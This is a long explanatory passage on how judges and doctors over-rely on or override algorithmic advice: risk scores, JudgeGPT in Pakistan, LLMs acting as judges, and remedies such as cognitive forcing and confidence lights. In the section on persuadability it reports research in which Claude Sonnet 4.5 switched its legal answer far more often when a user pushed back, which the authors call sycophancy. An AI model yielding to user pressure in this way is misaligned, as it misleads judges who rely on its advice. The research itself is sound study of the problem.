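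These results seem to contradict the Wisconsin trial, where the judge looked better than the tool, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while the trial compared the judge with a tool whose recommendations were harsher. The Wisconsin judge may also have been unusually good, or the algorithm in the other city more accurate. For the 90% of judges who did worse than the algorithm, the evidence suggests algorithm aversion or poor selection of cases rather than too much deference.

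### Who bears the departures from advice?

Judges do not depart from risk scores in the same way for all defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, citing a study by Stevenson and Doleac, report that in Virginia a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would depart from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied.

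Ho found something similar among the low-risk offenders whom the tool recommended for alternatives to jail. Judges were 6% less likely to give Black offenders an alternative punishment than similar white offenders, and the Black offenders' jail terms were a month longer on average. When Ho looked at risk scores alone, however, judges sentenced the two groups about equally harshly.

Selective adherence, in which judges follow a tool's advice more often for some groups than for others, can produce unequal results even if the advice is the same for everyone. Suppose a tool recommends probation for 100 Black and 100 white offenders, and judges follow that advice for 60 of the Black offenders and 70 of the white offenders. If the rest go to jail, ten more Black offenders than white offenders are jailed.

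Researchers disagree about whether Kentucky's risk-score reform widened racial disparities. Pruss (2023) reports in *Ghosting the Machine* that it did, because judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Green and Chen report that Stevenson's study of the same reform found no effect on racial disparities. Results can depend on whether a study compares judges within the same county, since judges in some counties may follow the tool more than judges in others, which can produce a statewide gap.

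An experiment by Green and Chen suggests the pattern extends beyond judges. They asked 554 members of the public to predict misconduct by real defendants, and showed some of them a risk score. When the defendant was Black, a score higher than the participants' own predictions influenced them 26% more strongly, and they were 36% more likely to predict a risk above the score.

Overrides can also protect people from a tool's faults. Pruss notes that Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, because youth raises the score. Judges often departed from it in their favour. Whether these departures were mistakes depends on the purpose of the sentence. A researcher who measures success only by new arrests would count them as errors, since young people may be more likely to reoffend, but many judges also consider young people less to blame.

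### Ignoring a score, or citing it when convenient

In Pennsylvania, Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Nearly all the judges ignored it. Some did not know that they were supposed to use it, and one wondered whether the information would arrive by email. Others called it "worthless" or "a waste of time".

Distrust of algorithms explains only part of this. In response to years of opposition, the state commission removed the tool's most controversial feature, the risk score. The version judges received only encouraged them to order more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, usually a background report. Such a report can take 60 days, and in many counties it contains little that the judge couldn't learn by asking the defendant. One judge refused to keep people in jail for eight more weeks "because some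 computer program said so".

Many judges worried about racial bias or about overlooking the individual defendant, but most also wanted more data than they had. *Ghosting the Machine* describes four judges who strongly supported risk assessment. Only one of them regularly consulted this tool, and even that judge had never ordered a report because of it. Much of the time, the tool gave the judges no useful advice to reject, so it would be misleading to call all of this algorithm aversion.

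The courts Esthappan studied used tools that did give scores, and judges there made more use of them. He interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023 and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. He found that judges used scores selectively, drawing on a score only when it helped them with a difficulty.

A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said he looks for the reasons behind a high score when he has time. But if he has rushed into court unprepared, he goes straight to the number and infers from it what the prosecutor is likely to request. Another judge found scores most useful when they were very high or very low, because she learned little from a middling one.

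Judges also overrode scores that did not fit their view of the charge. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, whose long criminal record gave him a high score. She thought the recommended restrictions were absurd. In another case, she jailed a man despite his low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, which the tool did not take into account.

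Judges as a group seem to rely too much on the current charge when they decide bail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. Judges tended to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious, and to release high-risk people when it was minor. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. However, a single figure for "misconduct" does not capture how serious a new offence could be. A judge may reasonably jail someone who is unlikely to reoffend if the new offence could be a killing.

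The third difficulty was public criticism, especially in the two courts where judges stood for re-election. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cites a score to justify a release that the victim opposes. When a score did not support their decision, judges said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief reason. Most hearings that Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the decisions, whether or not the assessment actually guided them.

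Disagreeing with a high score was riskier for judges than disagreeing with a low one. A judge who releases someone with a high score may see the decision in the newspaper if it goes wrong. Judges told Esthappan of no comparable scrutiny when they jail someone with a low score. A low score can therefore protect a lenient judge who releases someone, and a high score can put pressure on that judge to detain, but a low score does little to restrain a harsh judge.

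### Is there automation bias in the courts?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They think this should ease fears that such tools cause automation bias. As an example of those fears, they cite *Automation bias in public administration*, a 2024 article by Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich that combines law and psychology.

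The two sides are partly writing about different people. Ruschemeier and Hondrich write about public administration, where override rates are much lower. Polish clerks rejected the software's profile in about 1% of cases, and RisCanvi's users in Catalonia disagree with it in about 3%. American judges have more independence than clerks, hear a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about the same defendant, and are used to rejecting recommendations from both.

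The records on American judges support Dyevre and Shahvaroughi on one important point, that judges do not generally treat the score as the answer. The Wisconsin judge went against it in about 30% of cases, and Kentucky's judges imposed money bail on most of the people the state wanted to release. The tools' influence also faded in three states, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges come to depend on them.

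It is less certain that risk tools have only a modest effect. A review of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that the odds of incarceration with a risk tool were 0.63 times the odds without one. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that is a fall from 50% to about 39%, which many people would not call small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect may be much smaller.

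Even if risk scores have a small average effect, judges may still handle wrong scores badly. Over-reliance occurs when a judge follows a wrong score although other evidence could have revealed the error. In the Wisconsin trial, seeing the PSA changed about 6% of decisions, but the trial was too small to show whether most of these changes were improvements or mistakes. Judge Brown turns straight to the number when he is unprepared, which looks like the mental shortcut that Mosier and colleagues described among pilots. One interview cannot show how common this habit is. In mock-judge experiments, wrong ratings swayed people, including many who did not fully accept them.

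Needless jailings also remain hard to study. Researchers can estimate how many occur from random assignment or from differences between judges, but they cannot identify the individual cases and ask what the judge overlooked. New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes, because many crimes go unreported and police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

The evidence comes from a few tools, almost all in American courts, and may not hold in other countries. In Spain, the judge who refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order cited her VioGén score. The American tools are also unusually easy to question. They use a few facts that are mostly in the file already, so a judge can see when an old conviction or the defendant's youth explains a high score. A tool that drew on hundreds of details, or presented its advice as a well-written argument, would be harder to check,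 and judges might resist it less often.

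## What changes when judges consult a language model?

Unlike a risk score, a language model can propose an outcome, cite precedents and write the full decision, so the judge may end up reviewing a draft instead of forming a view. The written reasons may also convince the judge of an outcome they would have rejected as a bare recommendation.

Mistakes in a draft also vary in how hard they are to find. Anyone who looks up a cited case will notice if it does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to discover that the court never held what the draft claims. Many legal questions have no agreed answer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an American appeals judge who consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, a question on which lawyers could reasonably disagree.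 If a judge adopts the model's answer to such a question, nobody can prove it wrong, so the measures of over-reliance that work for mammograms do not work here.

In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University sent a survey about AI to 502 randomly selected American federal judges, and 112 answered. More than 60% of the respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Only 22.4%, or about 25 judges, used AI tools weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). With so few answers, these figures are only a rough guide to all federal judges.

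### A nationwide trial in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and a backlog of 2.26 million cases, mostly in the trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested whether a language model could help. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and cites them in footnotes the judge can open.

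The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts to three groups. The judges had volunteered and made up about half of the country's trial judges.

| Group | Judges | Training | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | Six lectures on using the tool in court work | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT with general training | 180 | A course on technology and law | 10 | 25 |
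| No JudgeGPT | 182 | The same general course | – | – |

The targeted course included practical assignments and repeated instructions to check the tool's answers against the sources. Judges who received the tool without this course used it much less. In the third group, which did not receive the tool, 55% of members described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The trial therefore compares judges who had a specialised tool with judges who could still use a general one.

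Mehmood and colleagues tested whether JudgeGPT sped up Pakistan's courts. Court records there count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where many judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in March 2024 with districts where few or none had. In the median district, about 20% of judges were in this early group. They estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%) than it would have with no judges in the group.

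This is a surprisingly large effect. If it came entirely from the 20% of judges with early access, those judges must have resolved about 32% more cases each. Yet judges in the trial decided an average of about 115 cases a month, and those with targeted training sent just over 200 prompts in their first 40 weeks. That is about one prompt for every five cases. Something else about these districts may explain part of the increase. The researchers found little difference in the districts' earlier trends, and the result held up when they left out one region at a time, but they have only one year of court records after the tool's introduction.

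### Did the rulings get worse?

Judges who decide faster may decide less carefully, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to other judges within the trial courts. In the median district, appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by about 0.15, less than 1% of the usual rate. The decline could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large increase.

Appeals are an indirect measure of mistakes. Some losing parties cannot afford to appeal, and others have no lawyer to notice that the judge misread a precedent. Fluent reasons might also discourage an appeal against a wrong ruling. The number of successful appeals would be more informative, but Pakistani appeals can take years.

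The researchers also collected about 4,000 rulings that the judges submitted through their courses, and used a GPT model to compare earlier and later rulings by the same judge. It rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model's ratings 70.6% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%).

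This is some evidence that the writing improved. But a GPT model may favour prose that another GPT model helped to write, and the judges' later rulings contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-generated. A clear, well-organised judgment can also find for the wrong party, and a reader who sees only the ruling cannot tell whether it leaves out an important piece of evidence.

In the chat logs, nearly 60% of judges' prompts sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over part of the substance by asking the model to assess what the right decision was, produce the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. If judges with targeted training sent prompts of this last kind at the average rate, each sent about 40 of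 them. The training shifted judges towards summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent an answer.

Mehmood and colleagues did not measure how often JudgeGPT was wrong, or whether judges adopted its wrong answers. Judges could have accepted all of its mistakes and still closed more cases, with better-written rulings and without an increase in appeals. Lawyers could measure both by checking a sample of the answers in JudgeGPT's logs and then looking for its mistakes in the rulings that followed.

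Newer models have long surpassed the GPT-4 models behind JudgeGPT. Judges would probably get fewer wrong answers from them, but would also have less reason to keep checking the answers.

### How good is the advice?

If a model decides cases better than judges do, deferring to it might improve their rulings. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared the two by giving GPT-4o a case that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The case was an appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia.

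Spamann and Klöhn had varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was relevant to the legal question, while the defendant's later conduct arguably was not. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table gives approximate percentages, some calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

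| Conviction upheld when | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supported the conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
| Precedent supported reversal | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Defendant was sympathetic | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Defendant was unsympathetic | 84% | 93% | 77% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character. The judges did the opposite, although none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The percentages in the judges' column are imprecise because there were only 31 judges. The full precedent and trial judgment were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries, which may have left out relevant details. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other settings and newer models, some of which could read the full documents. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the model still decided more like the students than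 like the judges.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, since few people would say that students judge better than professionals. This argument is weak because students can be right about a particular question even if they would make poor judges overall. Three of the judges reversed the conviction although their own written reasons pointed towards upholding it. But experienced judges sometimes have good reason to depart from a rule that would produce an unjust result. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, there is no objective standard for deciding who did better.

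For their next experiment, described in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) chose a case for which they could define a correct answer. They gave GPT-5 a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident, which 61 federal judges had already decided. GPT-5 made no errors, but the judges sometimes did. The judges would have made fewer mistakes on this question if they had deferred to GPT-5.

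Deference would have a different effect in a case like the war-crimes appeal. If all 31 judges had adopted GPT-4o's usual answer, their rulings would have been more uniform and the defendant's character would have mattered less. Some people would welcome this as removing a bias, while others would regret the loss of mercy.

A model's written reasons may not help a judge much in deciding whether to trust its answer. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to apply legal realism, which they describe as allowing judges to depart from formal law for moral or practical reasons. They used the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him, where realism might have favoured reversal. GPT-4o again upheld the conviction, but this time justified it by the need to hold people who enable war crimes accountable. A judge who asked for a second opinion from a different legal perspective would have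 received new arguments for the same result and might have become more confident in it for no good reason.

### The influence of a skilled advocate

Judges should listen to arguments, but a party should not win merely because it has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how strongly the quality of advocacy affects a model's decisions, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed with one another.

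Researchers had four language models act as advocates and write a total of 1,200 arguments. They then presented each case, with one argument for each side, to 20 versions of various models acting as judge, and the advocates were assigned to sides at random. The stronger advocates won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was the judge. Each advocate would have won about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

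Some of this influence may be desirable, because a good argument can point out something the judge had missed. To test whether the stronger advocates were winning because they thought of better points, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made. If so, the summary should have helped the weaker advocates catch up. The gap barely narrowed, which suggests that presentation mattered a good deal, although a weaker model may also have made poorer use of the same points.

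It is hard to say which arguments should have won, because two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one in only 100, which is little better than chance. The experiment also had no human judges, so it does not show that models are easier to sway than people.

Swapping the order of the arguments, which should not matter, changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Random variation could explain the changes for the steadiest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because its answers also varied from run to run when it received no arguments. Random variation cannot explain the 58%, which came from GPT-5-nano, a small model with its reasoning set to the minimum.

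If judges defer to a model that favours the better advocate, that advocate gains an advantage even when rhetoric does not sway the judges themselves. Suppose that in evenly balanced cases, a judge working alone sides with the better advocate 50% of the time and the model does so 65% of the time. If the judge adopts the model's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of which side it favours, the better advocate will win 57.5% of these cases, or 75 more per 1,000. Parties who can pay for better lawyers or better AI would get most of those extra wins.

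When a judge tests a model's advice by arguing against it, the model may change its answer because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with its user, rather than the strength of the argument. In another experiment, Suttle and Lillis first had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed its answer less often when it saw its earlier one.

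### Two withdrawn rulings

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with generative AI. The rulings misquoted state law, referred to people who had no part in the case and attributed made-up quotes to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Neals (2025), a federal judge in New Jersey, wrote to the courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research in a securities case, although the judge's chambers prohibited this. The court then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual review, which includes checking the citations. Neals withdrew the draft after a defence lawyer pointed out errors in it.

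Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, gave a similar account of a temporary restraining order. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI research tool, to help draft the order, and the court issued an early version that had not gone through the final review. Wingate replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight".

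On these accounts, both rulings resulted mainly from failures to check rather than from automation bias, since reviewers cannot give too much weight to a draft they never saw. The intern and the clerk may have shown automation bias by trusting the output so much that they saw no need to look up the sources. Or they may have relied too much on their colleagues, expecting someone else to check the draft later. Neither judge explained whether he had read the draft before the court issued it. A judge who read it, had doubts and approved it anyway because the AI's reasoning seemed sound would show automation bias much more clearly.

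Withdrawn rulings are also a poor guide to how common the problem is. Opposing lawyers can easily prove that a quotation is invented. But if a model gave too little weight to one side's best argument and the judge went along with it, the losing party would see only a ruling it disagreed with.

A trial judge told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for parts of a Texas election-law case. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on his statement, though it was not certain that it was reviewing the same case. It quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). The court was not responding to a known AI error.

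Lawyers and people who represent themselves have made far more of these mistakes in public than judges have. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, cites a database of 1,598 cases involving AI-drafted submissions with invented sources. An opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find such an error before the judge rules, but lawyers see an error in the judge's draft only after the court has issued the ruling.

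### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have given professional judges a mixture of right and wrong advice from a language model. The Pakistani trial involved real judges, but nobody recorded which answers were wrong. Agudo and colleagues knew which advice was wrong, but their participants were volunteers who saw only a rating of guilt, without reasons. In the GPT-4o trial, planted errors misled trained physicians, but judges may be more used to finding flaws in a well-written argument.

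The closest legal evidence concerns default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. The court must first confirm that the claim meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI tool that recommends an answer for each requirement. People with the tool generally did better than people without it and better than the tool alone. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. This is encouraging for routine work in which each item has a right answer that a reviewer can look up.

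A similar experiment with judges could use mistakes that any lawyer would recognise, such as a misquoted statute or a precedent cited for the opposite of what the court held. Some judges would write a ruling from the case file alone, while others would also receive a draft, either sound or flawed. For questions without an agreed answer, researchers could give half the judges a draft favouring the claimant and the other half an equally polished draft favouring the defendant. Any difference beyond chance in how often the two groups found for the claimant would show how much the drafts had influenced them, even if nobody could say which judges were right.

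## What reduces over-reliance, and at what cost?

A remedy can stop people from following wrong advice by making them follow all advice less often. If the tool is usually right, they may then make more mistakes. A fair test therefore also has to report how often people still follow correct advice. The evidence on remedies comes mostly from doctors and online volunteers, not judges.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

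Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty judgement. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

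| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. But participants also seem to have used right suggestions less, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. At these rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the tool is wrong in more than about one case in five. The three versions of forcing did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over simply waiting.

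Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, cognitive forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. However, *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

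When the advice is good, deciding before seeing it may lower accuracy and take more time. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either from the start or only after writing down their own answers. Doctors who consulted it from the start scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, although this difference was also uncertain.

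Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's output, so their trial does not show how well deciding first protects doctors from bad advice. In the experiments with mock judges, deciding first did little to protect the final verdict. In the trial with doctors, those who decided first pasted their answers into the chat, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to shift towards those answers. An office that wants an independent second opinion should keep the official's answer from the software until both have finished.

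Even if recording a decision before seeing the AI's advice does not improve decisions, it lets the office measure how often the advice changes people's minds.

### Explanations

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance on AI advice and sometimes increase it, even though a reviewer who sees a system's reasons should be able to spot the bad ones. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and do not study what it says.

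Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer another reason. Checking an explanation often takes as much effort as doing the task, so people skip the check. The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, while others got written directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

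The highlighted route did not reduce over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in the largest ones, where finding the exit alone was hard work. Written directions did not help even there, because people had to trace them step by step. In a later test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors obvious, and none of the 15 people in that group followed a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people readily reject wrong advice once they can see that it is wrong.

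The same reasoning applies to the clerk whose system is wrong once in 200 claims. For this clerk, a ten-minute check of a file with an odd detail takes more time than it saves. Suppose an explanation pointed to the exact document behind the recommendation and cut the check to three minutes without making it less reliable. Per 1,000 claims, the clerk would spend about five hours on checks, catch four of the five errors and save eight hours of later work. With a long rationale that took ten minutes to verify, the check would still take more time than it saved.

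De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which left people to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. As with the mazes, someone who sees the full solution to either task can check it directly.

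Medical explanations seldom work like that. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians what was causing patients' breathing failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a sound AI model and some with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the X-ray that led to the model's answer.

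| Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI | No explanation | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. One biased model predicted pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age far from the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Clinicians could see the highlighting, but they had to realise that a bright patch over a collarbone was a reason to distrust the diagnosis.

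Other studies of medical images also found that explanations helped little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that neither heatmaps nor a list of the features behind a suggestion did much to stop radiologists from following wrong ratings of mammograms.

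Explanations from a language model might work better because they can be written in words a doctor understands. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

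Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing doctors the model's reasoning helps them catch its errors, but their figures do not clearly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without. The advantage of showing reasoning may have come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but reasoning had no significant advantage in the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong.

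Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to keep alternatives in mind, yet radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five followed the first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form, so a few unusual cases may have produced this result.

### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

People might rely on a tool more sensibly if they knew how often it was right and in which cases it was likely to be wrong. *First Impressions* cites an experiment on estimating house prices in which showing the model's confidence in each answer brought people's trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But in the experiment with meals, participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only an explanation.

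*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, released in June 2026, tested a combination of cues with 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. It came from the team that had earlier planted errors in GPT-4o's advice to physicians. The participants diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a rating with a coloured light.

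Three models produced the rating: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the trial's registry entry, each model gives a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averages the scores. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. One low score can be enough to turn the light red. If the usual accuracy is 90% and the models give 95%, 90% and 60%, the average is 82% and the light is red.

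Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points. If the errors lowered scores by a similar amount here, the cues recovered about half of the loss. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light, because the same physicians saw both.

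The light could fail when the models share the error. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so the rating models had not made those mistakes and may have detected them easily. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistakes. It would have given a wrong diagnosis because it rated that diagnosis as likely, and the other two models might rate it the same way.

Shared errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

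Suppose an adviser makes 100 errors, and two other models each miss 30 of them. If their failures are independent, both will miss about nine errors. If they fail on the same cases, both will miss 30. When both miss an error, the physician sees a reassuring light next to a wrong diagnosis and has less reason to check than with no light. A trial could measure this harm by using the models' naturally occurring errors, including some that all of them rate highly.

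### Warnings and training

The wording of a warning can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had volunteers classify images of tissue from invented patients, first with an AI that made systematic errors and then without it. Participants told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than those told it was right 80% of the time. The first group was also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after it was gone. Earlier studies by Kim and Song had found no difference between the two wordings.

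In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked alone. The task was easy without help, so the AI's main effect was to introduce errors. A general warning also doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong, so people may reject good advice along with the bad.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video in which experts explained the limitations of AI. Others saw a video about its strengths, a video covering both, or no video. The videos made little difference to how often the radiologists followed the AI's suggestions, whether those were right or wrong.

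Longer training has had mixed results. Twenty hours of instruction did not prevent physicians from following GPT-4o's errors, though it may have reduced the harm. Before today's AI tools, researchers tried to teach doctors to recognise their own errors of judgement. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which such training reduced diagnostic errors among mental health professionals, and a study of medical students in which it made no difference. Training aimed at a particular tool may be more useful, since it can teach people which kinds of answer to check. The course for Pakistani judges steered them away from the questions on which a language model is most likely to invent an answer.

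### Accountability

People who have to answer for their mistakes have more reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a simple version of this with money. Their 114 participants earned one cent for each large maze they solved in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong suggestions less often at the higher rate. The higher pay may have worked better than the bonus Beck and colleagues offered because anyone who tries hard enough can find the exit of a maze.

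Having to justify a decision to a supervisor can have the same effect as the 50 cents, or it can push people to agree with the system. McLaughlin and Spiess's model helps to explain when each happens. Suppose a court doubles the personal consequences a judge faces for both needless jailings and bad releases, whatever the system recommended. The judge will still release defendants up to the same level of risk, because both losses have doubled, but avoiding a mistake now matters twice as much to the judge, so more checking is worthwhile. If the court instead doubles the consequences only for mistakes made by going against the recommendation, the judge will sometimes follow advice that seems wrong.

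Offices that demand reasons only for overrides are closer to the second arrangement. A supervisor could instead pick decisions at random, including those that follow the AI's advice, and ask the official to explain the evidence in each. Because officials would not know which cases the supervisor will pick, they could not avoid scrutiny by agreeing with the AI.

Even well-designed accountability can make people too cautious. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite evidence that experts who feel strongly responsible for their own decisions sometimes reject good advice. But in the aneurysm study, two radiologists felt that the legal risk obliged them to follow up an alert they doubted. Accountability can lead people to resist the system or defer to it, depending on which mistake they expect to be blamed for.

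### Changing the work itself

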